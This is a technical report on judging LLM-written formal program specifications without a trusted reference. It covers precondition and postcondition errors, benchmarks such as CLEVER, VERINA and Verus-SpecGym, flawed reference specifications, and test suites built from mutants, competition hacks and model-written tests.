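# Evaluating LLM-written formal specifications without a ground truth: combining proofs with testing

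## Formal specifications and the ways they can be wrong

A formal specification describes in logic what a computer program must do. It defines how the program's output must relate to its input, but not how the program computes that output. Engineers can then use formal verification to prove, with a computer checking every step, that the program meets its specification on all inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library among the systems that have been verified.

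Experts used to write the specifications by hand, but large language models now also write them from requests in plain English. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 such tasks drawn from programming competitions. The best model's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, while those of the other frontier models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. Some of the failed specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Judging a specification without a trusted answer to compare it with first requires defining what makes a specification wrong.

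### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle correctly, and the postcondition defines how the output must relate to a valid input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, illustrates both with a program that removes the element at position *k* from an array, counting from zero. The precondition is that *k* is smaller than the length of the array. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, everything before position *k* stays the same, and everything after it moves one place to the left. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and *k* = 2, the output [1, 2, 4, 5] satisfies all three clauses, while [1, 2, 4] breaks the one about length. The same array with *k* = 5 fails the precondition.

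Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and C for the program. The program satisfies the specification when, for every input *x* on which it terminates,

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x)).

Because the formula is an implication, it is true whenever P(x) is false, whatever C returns. A program may therefore do anything on inputs that don't satisfy its precondition.

### Too permissive and too restrictive

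Sorting is the usual example of how easily a specification goes wrong, and *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing specifications, opens with it. Most people asked to specify a sorting program would start with "the output is in order", meaning that each number is no larger than the next. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], this postcondition accepts [1, 2, 6, 7], but it also accepts [1, 42, 100] and the empty list, because nothing in it connects the output to the input. Goldweber and colleagues point out that a program whose only line returns an empty list would meet this specification. They fix it by adding a second clause, "and the output is a rearrangement of the input", which they express by requiring the two lists to be equal as multisets (collections in which repetitions count and order does not).

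The rearrangement requirement is just as necessary when a program sorts only part of a list. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification for a program that sorts only the elements at positions divisible by three. It requires that the output be a rearrangement of the input, that the other positions keep their contents, and that the elements at the chosen positions be in order. Without the first requirement, a program could meet the specification by filling the chosen positions with any increasing numbers.

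A specification is *too permissive* if it accepts some wrong behaviour, as "the output is in order" does on its own, and *too restrictive* if it rejects some correct behaviour. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found that two of 188 specifications generated by their own system were mildly too restrictive. These specifications imposed constraints the task hadn't asked for, such as a rule for breaking ties, which a correct program could fail by breaking ties differently. A single specification can also have both faults. If "no larger than the next" becomes "smaller than the next" in the first sorting specification, it still accepts an empty list as the output for every input, and it now also rejects the correct output for any list with a repeated number.

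A more demanding precondition makes the specification as a whole more permissive, because it reduces the set of inputs for which the program's behavior is constrained. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The paper's flawed specification for this program requires a non-empty array as input and a result at least as large as every element. It is too permissive in two ways. The postcondition allows the program to return 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and the precondition allows it to return anything for the empty array, where the original program returns −1.

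A lax precondition has the opposite effect. Binary search finds an item quickly by relying on the array being sorted, but in one of the faulty specifications that Agarwal and colleagues give for it, the precondition checks only the array's length. A correct binary search may well fail on an unsorted array, so it cannot meet a specification that allows one.

Each direction has a degenerate case at its extreme. Silva and colleagues call a specification *vacuous* if no input meets its precondition. Every program satisfies it, because P(x) is never true. They call a specification *infeasible* if, for some valid input, no output meets the postcondition. No program that terminates on that input can satisfy it. The sorting example becomes infeasible if "a rearrangement of the input" is mistakenly written as "equal to the input". For [2, 1], the output would then have to be [2, 1] and also be in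 order. Goldweber and colleagues discuss this mistake and describe its effect in practice. The developer has a correct sorting program but cannot complete the proof, and must search the program, the proof and the specification for the cause.

### The tools, and proofs that do not arrive

Proof assistants are one of the two main kinds of software for checking programs against specifications. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (called Coq in older papers), a person or a language model writes a proof step by step and the tool checks it. The Lean manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs, so the part people must trust is small. Proof assistants can express almost any argument, but using them takes a lot of work.

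Dafny and Verus belong to the other kind. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for the language Rust. In both, the programmer writes the precondition after the word "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures", and adds hints such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). The tool turns all this into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides many such formulas automatically. Ye and colleagues note that SMT solvers cover limited kinds of reasoning and behave as black boxes, so a failed proof is hard to debug.

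Velvet, a verifier by Feng and colleagues, is built into Lean and also uses SMT solvers. In their paper, it produces 15 formulas for a small program with a loop that tests whether a number is not prime. Automation proves 14 of them. The last is the number-theoretic fact that a number is prime exactly when it has no divisor between 2 and its square root, and someone has to supply a proof of it or use a prover. A *prover* is a program, now often a language model, that searches for a proof, which a separate checker then verifies.

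Proof attempts are often *inconclusive*, meaning that they yield neither a proof of the statement nor a proof of its negation. The statement may be false, or it may be true but the prover was too weak or ran out of time. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes of running Verus: proved, rejected (the attempt finished and failed) and unresolved (it never finished). Even a rejected statement may be true, since proofs of true statements often fail at first. When Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 short proofs about simple specifications, such as sorting and finding the larger of two numbers, 21 of them needed extra lines to help the verifier, 1.7 lines on average.

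### What "it verifies" leaves open

A successful proof, by contrast, is solid evidence about the program. It shows that C satisfies (P, Q), but not that (P, Q) is what anyone wanted. For example, if the postcondition is always true, written "ensures true" in Dafny, then Q(x, C(x)) holds for every input and output, and any terminating program verifies, including one that returns nonsense.

Less obvious versions get past human and automated review. Silva and colleagues describe a benchmark program that computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be zero or more, yet it is labelled "strong" in the benchmark, meaning that it allows exactly one output for each valid input. Silva and colleagues replaced the whole program with a single line that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it, even though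 the original program returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

A weak specification also causes problems for code that calls the program. Dafny checks each piece of code using only the specifications of the pieces it calls, not their implementations. Huang and colleagues explain that if the specification of a "largest element" program omits the requirement that the result be an element of the array, no program that calls it can rely on that fact, even though the code is correct.

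To measure how often acceptance by the verifier is misleading, Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 model-written Verus files that the verifier had accepted. They checked whether each specification was trivial, whether it judged a set of test cases correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a trusted one. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. This probably understates the share of correct specifications, since 55.0% of the flagged files were flagged only because the attempt to prove equivalence failed. Only 104 files had trivial specifications.

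Acceptance is still some evidence that a specification is right. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted specifications equivalent to the trusted one, against 14.5% of those in files that failed at the proof stage. But acceptance rates are a poor way to compare tools, because weaker specifications are easier to prove. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, an adapted version of AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files past the verifier, and StarVerus got 73.4%. Yet Verus could prove that 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

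### Faulty specifications in verified systems

Experts also make these mistakes, in systems far larger than a sorting program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, two of them in specifications. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching, so the proofs had prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

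The better-known of the two specification bugs concerns IronFleet, a system written in Dafny that lets several machines act as a single reliable server. Networks sometimes duplicate messages, and clients resend a request when they suspect it got lost, so a server needs to recognise repeats to ensure that each request takes effect exactly once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off duplicate handling, and the altered server still verified.

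IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap but did not consider it a fault, because their understanding of the property they had proved did not include exactly-once behaviour. They added a source code comment to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications built on such a server generally expect the guarantee. The disagreement is about what the specification was for, so no proof could settle it.

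The other specification bug, in a system called Chapar, was a real example of "ensures true". A check in a client program repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail.

Seven years later, Goldweber and colleagues searched specifically for specification bugs. They examined six open-source systems verified in Dafny and found ten bugs, which the systems' developers confirmed. Most of the bugs made a specification too permissive. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, code that returned a single zero byte for every input would have met the specifications of the top-level "encrypt" and "decrypt" operations. The specification of a verified file server allowed an implementation that always answers certain requests with an error.

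The oddest case was QBFT, a protocol by which computers in a blockchain network reach agreement even if some of them are malicious. Its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do, and three of the ten bugs were in that model. One made the attacker too weak by preventing it from forwarding certain signed data it had received. The other two allowed messages carrying signatures that their sender had never received. The errors masked each other, so when Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction on the attacker, the proof of the whole system's safety failed, and they could construct a concrete violation. A model of the attacker is an assumption, much like a precondition, and assuming too much makes the final guarantee too permissive.

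### Two meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Researchers usually describe the two directions of error with the words "sound" and "complete", and they do not agree on which is which. Ye and colleagues compare a generated specification with a *reference specification*, one that people trust as correct and use to grade others. The generated specification is sound if every program that satisfies it also satisfies the reference, and complete if every program that satisfies the reference also satisfies it. With P and Q for the reference and P′ and Q′ for the generated version, this comes to four conditions, for all inputs *x* and outputs *y*:

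- P′ is sound when P(x) ⇒ P′(x).
- P′ is complete when P′(x) ⇒ P(x).
- Q′ is sound when P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y).
- Q′ is complete when P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y).

In the array example, the precondition "*k* is smaller than the length minus one" is unsound because it excludes the last element. The precondition "*k* is smaller than the length plus one" is incomplete because it allows a position that does not exist.

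Wang and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" in the same way. Huang and colleagues start from an existing program and call a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, which is what a verifier proves. They call it complete if it allows nothing else. Feng and colleagues define the words similarly, but compare the specification with the intended outputs. Agarwal and colleagues agree with VERINA on postconditions but swap the two words for preconditions, which they treat as sets of inputs.

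| Work | Postcondition rejects every wrong output | Postcondition accepts every correct output | Precondition admits every valid input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | sound | complete | sound |
| Wang and colleagues | sound | complete | sound |
| Agarwal and colleagues | sound | complete | complete |
| Huang and colleagues | complete | sound | complete |
| Feng and colleagues | complete | sound | sound |

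The rest of this report uses "sound" and "complete" as VERINA defines them. A specification is sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts all correct programs. One that is too permissive is therefore unsound, and one that is too restrictive is incomplete.

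## Limits of comparing with a trusted reference specification

The most direct way to grade a specification is to compare it with one that people already trust. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a Lean benchmark, counts a model's specification as correct only if the model proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification.

### How CLEVER works

CLEVER covers 161 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. Two of the missing tasks use Python values of any type, which Lean cannot represent faithfully. The third asks for an MD5 checksum, and its specification would have to describe the computation itself.

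For each task, the model reads a description in English and then has to do four things:

1. write a specification in Lean,
2. prove that it is equivalent to the reference,
3. write a program,
4. prove that the program satisfies the reference.

Lean checks both proofs, and the model gets credit only if both succeed. The fourth step uses the reference rather than the model's own specification, so that a bad specification does not affect the verdict on the program.

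Two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them. Write R(f, x) for "program f meets the reference on input x" and G(f, x) for the same statement about the generated specification. The model must then prove that, for every program f,

(∀x. R(f, x)) ⇔ (∀x. G(f, x)).

The implication from right to left makes the generated specification sound, and the one from left to right makes it complete.

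One easy task is to add two integers, x and y. The reference specification requires that the result minus x minus y equal zero, while a model's specification requires that the result equal x + y. Proving the two equivalent only requires rearranging an equation.

The reference has this roundabout form on purpose. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a specification can itself compute the answer, and a model could simply copy it. Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with a task that asks whether a list *q* is a palindrome whose sum is at most *w*. An obvious specification is

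result ⇔ (*q* is a palindrome) ∧ (sum of *q* ≤ *w*).

GPT-4o used the right-hand side as its program, and the correctness proof then needed little more than unfolding definitions. To prevent this, the benchmark's references are logical statements that Lean cannot evaluate by running them. The palindrome reference became four implications:

- If the result is true, *q* is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most *w*.
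- If *q* is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is more than *w*, the result is false.

With this version, GPT-4o's proof failed.

Yang and colleagues consider the rule unnecessarily strict when the only goal is to grade specifications, because there is then no program for the specification to reveal. About 40% of their human-written Rocq specifications use executable recursive functions. When they banned such functions, the specifications became longer and the proofs substantially harder.

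### Results in 2025 and 2026

Thakur and colleagues tested four models, two of them also with COPRA, an agent that searches for Lean proofs. Each of the six setups had ten minutes per task. Between 71% and 87% of the generated specifications compiled, but no setup proved more than three of them equivalent to the reference. No setup completed more than one task (0.6%) from start to finish. Yang and colleagues cite this rate as a sign that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between models, and five of the six setups did get the same score.

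Those results are now out of date. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on the benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents had up to an hour per attempt (four hours for Kimi) and could compile their work, search Lean's library and revise their proofs.

| Best result, out of 161 tasks | Specification proved equivalent | Program proved correct | Both |
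|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Sosso and colleagues | 67 | 105 | 59 |

The newer agents had more time and better tools, and Claude had up to three attempts at the specifications, so the table does not separate the models' progress from these advantages. It does show that the method allows success rates above 0.6%. The 102 tasks that even the best agent failed are more informative, because many of those failures were not the agent's fault.

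### The use of a second specification

Ye and colleagues object that CLEVER's method requires the kind of specification it is meant to produce. Developers who already had a sound and complete specification would use it and have little reason to generate another.

This objection is decisive for a developer with a new request, who has no reference specification to compare with. But a benchmark uses a model's success rate on tasks with known answers to estimate its success rate on tasks without them. VERINA relies on the same reasoning. It also grades specifications against references, although its evaluator uses tests when a proof attempt is inconclusive.

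So the objection limits where the method applies but doesn't make the scores meaningless. The scores measure how well a model has done on short exercises, though, and a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular specification is right.

### The cost of references

Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and cross-review Rocq references for all 164 HumanEval tasks, and the writers and reviewers had years of experience with theorem proving. For CLEVER, writing a reference took 25 minutes on average and sometimes more than an hour. Reviewing it took another 15 minutes on average, which brings the total to roughly 107 hours for the whole set.

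Writing a trusted reference specification for each program is practical for a benchmark of short exercises that many researchers will reuse, but it becomes an obstacle when the programs are harder or the collection has to be large. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriEquivBench* that two prominent Dafny benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and CloverBench, contain only 215 examples between them, all simple.

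Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark has 2,389 problems and uses no human-written references, which saved the labour of writing them. Its programs are also more intricate, with an average of 5.4 independent paths through the code for the problems taken from the website LeetCode, compared with 2.4 for the hand-written part of Dafny-Synthesis. But models wrote the specifications, and Zeng and colleagues could rigorously confirm the detailed versions for only 7% to 8% of the problems.

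### Errors in the references

Human-written references can also contain errors. In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) built a checker that compares a program, its specification and its English description with one another. They applied it to the 50 hand-written programs in Dafny-Synthesis and found six incorrect ones (12%).

Zeng and colleagues, who give that figure as 10%, then ran their own check of whether the specifications for the same programs force the output that the code produces. They found nine more entries, another 18%, with ambiguous specifications or faulty code. One specification, for example, doesn't require an array to keep its length. They repaired only eight of the 14 faulty entries.

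Some requests allow several answers, so an ambiguous specification is not always a mistake. The combined 28% is therefore best read as the share of entries that needed further review.

The problem is worse in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues let their agents report that an equivalence was impossible to prove because one of the two specifications was wrong, if they gave an argument or a counterexample. Their audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. Although language models reported these errors, which would normally be a reason for caution, the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of the reports.

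The palindrome reference is among the 80. It was meant to show how to write a reference that models cannot exploit, but it is too permissive. All four of its implications hold whenever the result is false, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. The last two implications add no constraint because they are the contrapositives of the first two.

Most of the errors came from the difficulty of expressing things in Lean, which affected 48 of the 80 references. The most common was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, one task is to compute a remainder after division by *p*. Its reference requires that *p* be positive *and* that the result be right, when it should require the right result *if* *p* is positive. No result can satisfy the reference at *p* = 0, so it is infeasible. In 12 other references, missing parentheses changed the meaning. Other errors were misreadings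 of the task, such as a reference that specifies the smallest prime when the task is to find the largest.

Testing the references beforehand seems to reduce errors. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues had several provers attempt correctness proofs for 49 CLEVER entries and all 189 VERINA entries. The attempts exposed errors in 17 of the CLEVER entries and six of the VERINA entries, counting mistakes in the reference programs. Ye and colleagues had run each VERINA reference against correct and incorrect outputs, whereas CLEVER's annotators reviewed one another's work. The tasks also differ, so testing may not explain the whole gap.

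### How a bad reference distorts the score

A correct specification can fail the comparison when the reference is wrong. Claude proved equivalence with the reference on 67 of the 161 tasks (42%), but on 65 of the 80 tasks (81%) where both the reference and its supporting definitions were sound. Much of the model's apparent weakness was therefore due to flaws in the benchmark.

An incorrect specification can also pass the comparison if the reference contains the same mistake. GPT-5.4 wrote such a specification twice and Kimi did so once, and the equivalence proof succeeded in all three cases.

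CLEVER's theorem also has a loophole. If each of the two specifications is infeasible at some input, possibly a different one for each, then no program satisfies either specification on all inputs. Both sides of the ⇔ are then false for every f, so the theorem is true however much the specifications disagree elsewhere. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest closing the loophole by comparing the specifications input by input, or by requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification.

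Even a sound reference can reject a good specification, because a request in English often has more than one reasonable reading. The audit found 13 tasks where this happened. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, while the agents' specifications require the original order. Another task is to find a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts any number at which the polynomial's value is within a millionth of zero, but the description doesn't mention approximation, so the agents required an exact root.

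Sosso and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking Claude for every admissible reading of a task, up to four per task. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks, and only 15 matched the reference. A comparison with a single reference therefore partly measures whether the model happened to choose the same conventions as the annotator. More detailed requests should reduce the problem, so Ye and colleagues rewrote VERINA's short task descriptions to spell out the intent, the inputs and the expected output.

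### Equivalent specifications without a proof

Even when the reference is right and the generated specification is equivalent to it, the prover may fail to show this. Sun and colleagues, who used Dafny to compare specifications in 2023, noted that this can happen because of the tool's own limits.

Yang and colleagues measured how often provers can determine whether two specifications are equivalent. Of the Rocq specifications that passed their tests, 50 were written by people and 59 by models. For 29 tasks they had one of each, and they tried to prove that each specification in the pair implied the other. They obtained both proofs for nine pairs, one proof for three, and neither for 17. They manually inspected the three pairs with only one proof and found that all were equivalent, so in each case the prover had failed to prove a true implication.

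At least 12 of the 29 pairs are therefore equivalent, and the prover failed to prove 3 of them. The other 17 may or may not be equivalent, so the true share of equivalent pairs could be anything from 41% to 100%. This makes the proof rate of 31% nearly useless as an estimate of quality.

Equivalence is hard to prove because it concerns all inputs, which usually calls for induction, whereas a specification can often be checked on one concrete list by calculation. In CLEVER's original experiments, successful equivalence proofs averaged between 16 and 38 lines, depending on the setup, and successful correctness proofs between 6 and 14, which reflects the difference in difficulty. On VERINA, the provers that Ye and colleagues tried could prove soundness and completeness for fewer than 4% of generated specifications, although more than 40% passed the tests.

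This objection is much weaker now, at least for short functions and strong agents. In Claude's first run on CLEVER, only four of the 161 equivalence attempts ran out of time. In nearly all the other failures, Claude argued that the two specifications were not equivalent. After three runs, 65 of the 80 tasks with sound references had a proof of equivalence. Another 13 had a defensible but different reading, and Claude never wrote a valid specification for the remaining two. A typical proof attempt took about seven minutes and cost $1.17.

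The results of Yang and colleagues look much worse partly because their provers had only three attempts at each proof, with error messages between attempts, rather than an hour to work on it. The choice of prover still matters, since Kimi proved equivalence on just 44 of the same 80 tasks even with its longer time limit. All of these tasks are single short functions, so equivalence could again be hard to prove for larger programs.

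### What an equivalence proof covers

The main argument for using a reference specification is that an equivalence proof covers every input, which no test suite does. Yang and colleagues had an average of 756 correct input-output pairs per task, but a specification that is wrong on a single input outside that set would still pass.

Such errors are common. Several of CLEVER's faulty references fail only in a corner case that a test suite can easily miss, such as *p* = 0, the empty string or the number zero. By contrast, if the reference is correct and the generated specification is wrong at even one input, the two are not equivalent and Lean will not accept a proof that they are.

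Comparison can also expose errors when nobody knows which specification to trust. Feng and colleagues had flagged 18 CLEVER entries by automatically generating many inputs and looking for failures, but the later audit found 80 faulty references. Proving programs correct did not reveal every error either, since Claude produced verified programs for 34 of the tasks with faulty references or supporting definitions. About half of the errors were found only when an agent had to reconcile the reference with a second specification, written from the same request by an author who had never seen the first.

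## Building a test suite to use in place of a reference

A developer without a trusted reference specification can still check a specification against a set of labelled tests. *Positive tests* pair a valid input with a correct output, and a correct specification must accept them. It must reject *negative tests*, which have either an invalid input or a valid input with a wrong output.

### What each kind of test exposes

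Positive tests expose postconditions that are too restrictive, and negative tests expose those that are too permissive. The reverse is true for preconditions, because a more restrictive precondition makes the whole specification more permissive.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate all four cases with a program that returns the first position of a number in a sorted array, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent.

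| Test | Faulty specification it exposes | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Precondition requires each number to be larger than the last | Too permissive |
| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3] | Precondition checks only the array's length | Too restrictive |
| Correct output: −1 when searching the first array for 24 | Postcondition allows only positions where the number occurs | Too restrictive |
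| Wrong output: 3 when searching the first array for 20 | Postcondition allows any position where the number occurs | Too permissive |

A single specification may need more than one kind of test. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a model-written example in JML, a specification language for Java, for a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excludes valid characters such as "+", and the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become a capital letter, not necessarily the matching one. The verifier OpenJML still accepts the specification without errors. A positive test with the input "+" would reveal the error in the precondition, but revealing the error in the postcondition takes a negative test, such as the input "a" with the incorrect output "B".

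Ye and colleagues show why labelled tests can replace the reference in their definitions. They call a generated precondition P′ sound if P(x) ⇒ P′(x), where P is the reference precondition. This always holds for an invalid input, and for a valid input it holds exactly when P′(x) does. P′ is therefore sound on the test suite if it accepts every valid input in it. Similarly, a generated postcondition Q′ is sound on the suite if it rejects every wrong output. Once the labels are known, only the generated formula has to be evaluated, not the reference conditions P and Q.

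### Altering correct tests

VERINA's suites start from existing tests. Ye and colleagues built them in four steps:

1. They added positive tests, by hand and with language models, until the tests ran every line of the reference program. Lean has no robust tool for measuring this, so they measured it on a Python version and then inspected the Lean code by hand.
2. They altered each positive test to make at least three negative ones. If the output is true or false, only one wrong output exists, so they made one.
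3. They recorded whether each negative test violates the precondition or the postcondition.
4. They checked that the reference program and specification pass all the positive tests and none of the negative ones.

The result is a median of 5 positive and 12 negative tests per task. The largest suites have 13 positive and 27 negative tests.

The suite for removing an element from an array shows how a few well-chosen negative tests can expose an incomplete postcondition. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and *k* = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The suite also includes three wrong outputs that each violate only one clause: [1, 2, 4] violates the clause about length, [2, 2, 4, 5] the clause about earlier elements, and [1, 2, 4, 4] the clause about later elements. A generated postcondition that omitted one of the three clauses but was otherwise correct would accept one of these wrong outputs.

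### Running altered programs

Yang and colleagues' COINS, a framework for evaluating Rocq specifications, generates negative tests automatically using *mutants*, copies of the original program with a small deliberate change. Simple rules produce up to five mutants per task, for example by swapping + and −, replacing < with ≥, or changing 0 to 1. The positive tests, about 756 per task, come from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval.

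The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run every mutant on every existing input. Whenever its output differs from the original program's, save the input and the mutant's output as a negative test.
2. If this yields fewer than ten negatives, alter some inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an element from a list, and run the mutants again.
3. Choose ten of the saved negatives at random.

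Consider a three-line Python function that replaces negative whole numbers with zero:

```
def clip(x):
    if x < 0: return 0
    return x
```

The rules can change it in three places. Suppose the existing inputs are 5 and −2.

| Input | Original | Mutant A: `x >= 0` | Mutant B: `return 1` | Mutant C: `x < 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The first step saves three negatives: 0 for the input 5, and −2 and 1 for the input −2. Mutant C contributes none because it returns the same result as the original for every whole number. The second step might change the input −2 to −3, which adds the outputs −3 and 1 for the new input. This step continues until there are at least ten negatives.

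These tests show that the postcondition "the result is at least zero" is too weak, because it accepts 0 for the input 5. But they miss the fault in a postcondition that requires zero for negative inputs and a result of *at least* x for all others. This postcondition wrongly accepts 7 for the input 5, yet it rejects every negative test that the three mutants could produce, because none of them returns too large a number for a positive input. A mutant that returned x + 1 would expose the fault. Yang and colleagues also ask a language model to introduce subtle bugs of this kind, such as off-by-one errors.

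The second step also has a weakness, because the published algorithm doesn't check whether an altered input is still valid. If the input is invalid, a correct specification of the form P ⇒ Q accepts any output, and the test wrongly counts this as a fault.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the negative tests made no difference to the results. Six models produced 107 specifications that passed all the positive tests, and all 107 also passed the negative tests. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the positive tests and the simplicity of the programs. Simplicity is a plausible reason, but positive tests alone can't expose a postcondition that is too permissive, since one that is always true passes them all. Ten negative tests per task may have been too few. The procedure could also have missed some faults, because it counts a negative test as accepted only if a language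 model can prove that the specification accepts it.

### Inputs written to break programs

Negative tests made a large difference in Verus-SpecGym, whose tests come from the programming competition site Codeforces. The site's official tests provide valid inputs and correct outputs. Its users provide the rest through "hacks", which are inputs designed to make another contestant's program fail after it passes the official tests.

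Codeforces has a validator for each problem, which decides whether an input is valid, and a checker, which decides whether an output is correct. Agarwal and colleagues use their verdicts to label each hack:

- If the validator rejects the input, it becomes a negative test for the precondition.
- If the validator accepts the input, it becomes a positive test for the precondition.
- For a valid input, the hacked program's output becomes a positive test for the postcondition if the checker accepts it, and a negative test if the checker rejects it.

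They discard malformed inputs, such as the word "hello" in place of a number, because no specification receives them. They keep well-formed inputs that break a rule of the problem, such as a stick with length −1.

The tests are plain text and must be converted into Verus values. A language model writes one program to convert the text and another to convert it back, and Agarwal and colleagues accept the pair only if the round trip reproduces every test exactly. They keep only problems with at least five tests of each of the four kinds. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

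One problem is to divide the whole numbers from *l* to *r* into pairs with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that requires only that the numbers in each pair are not both even. Two hacks exposed the mistake. For the numbers 3 to 6, the hacked programs paired 3 with 6, and the postcondition accepted this.

To measure the effect of the negative tests, Agarwal and colleagues compared the results on positive tests alone with the results on all tests:

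| Model | Passed all positive tests | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Negative tests are necessary, since without them GPT-5.3-Codex would look almost as good as Gemini. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that hacks are especially valuable, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hacks, because the positive tests already include some and the official tests contain no negatives. Someone would have to run hacks and automatically generated negatives on the same specifications to find out whether hacks are better.

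Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many tests a suite needs. If a specification passes P of T tests, the probability that a random selection of *k* tests exposes it is

1 − C(P, *k*) / C(T, *k*),

where C(n, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from n. For a specification that passes 90 of 100 tests, this is about 67% with 10 tests and 98% with 30. In their data, a few dozen tests of each kind usually sufficed to expose a specification that failed the full suite, although correct outputs sometimes took 50 to 75. The estimate says nothing about faults that the full suite misses.

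### Tests written by a language model

New requests have no archive of hacks, but a language model can write tests directly from the request. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) studies this for Alloy, a language for specifying which arrangements of objects a system allows. A test in Alloy is a complete arrangement that a requirement should either allow or forbid, such as a list of people, courses, and who is enrolled in which course.

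Cunha and Macedo took 43 requirements from four teaching exercises and asked models to write equal numbers of positive and negative tests for each. The models saw the requirement in English and the types of objects involved, but no formal specification of it. Cunha and Macedo then checked the tests against a hidden reference specification.

When given several example tests, GPT-5 wrote 258 tests for $3.56, and 96% were valid. The share of valid tests fell to 79% with one example and 46% with none, mostly because of syntax errors. With the full set of examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81% and GPT-5 Mini 67%, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B produced only a handful of tests with correct syntax.

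To see whether the tests were useful, Cunha and Macedo ran them on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted for the same exercises.

| Positive and negative tests per requirement | Average share of wrong specifications missed |
|---|---|
| 1 of each | 38.1% |
| 2 of each | 17.0% |
| 3 of each | 9.9% |
| 4 of each | 7.5% |
| 5 of each | 6.4% |

The variety of tests matters as much as their number. One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses, and the most common mistake among the students who wrote specifications was to say that professors cannot be enrolled. GPT-5 wrote one test in which a student is enrolled and another in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled. The wrong specification passes both. A test that enrolls someone who is both a professor and a student would expose the mistake.

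These detection rates are somewhat optimistic for a developer without a reference. Cunha and Macedo calculated them only for requirements whose generated tests were all valid (35 of the 43 in the last row), and they needed the hidden reference to identify those requirements.

### What line coverage measures

Ye and colleagues cite full line coverage as evidence that their test suites are thorough. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the program, which may have little to do with how thoroughly they test the specification.

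Their own example shows that tests with full line coverage can miss a wrong postcondition. The reference program for removing an array element is a single call to a library function, so any one valid input covers every line, although the postcondition has three clauses. Suppose a generated postcondition also required the output to be non-empty. It would pass the test with five elements and fail only on an array with one element, which full line coverage doesn't require testing.

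Coverage is even less informative about negative tests, because altering an output by hand doesn't run any code. Cunha and Macedo note that code coverage also cannot measure suites written from requirements. Their alternative is to count how many known wrong specifications a suite exposes, which measures the right thing but requires a collection of them.

### Tasks with several right answers

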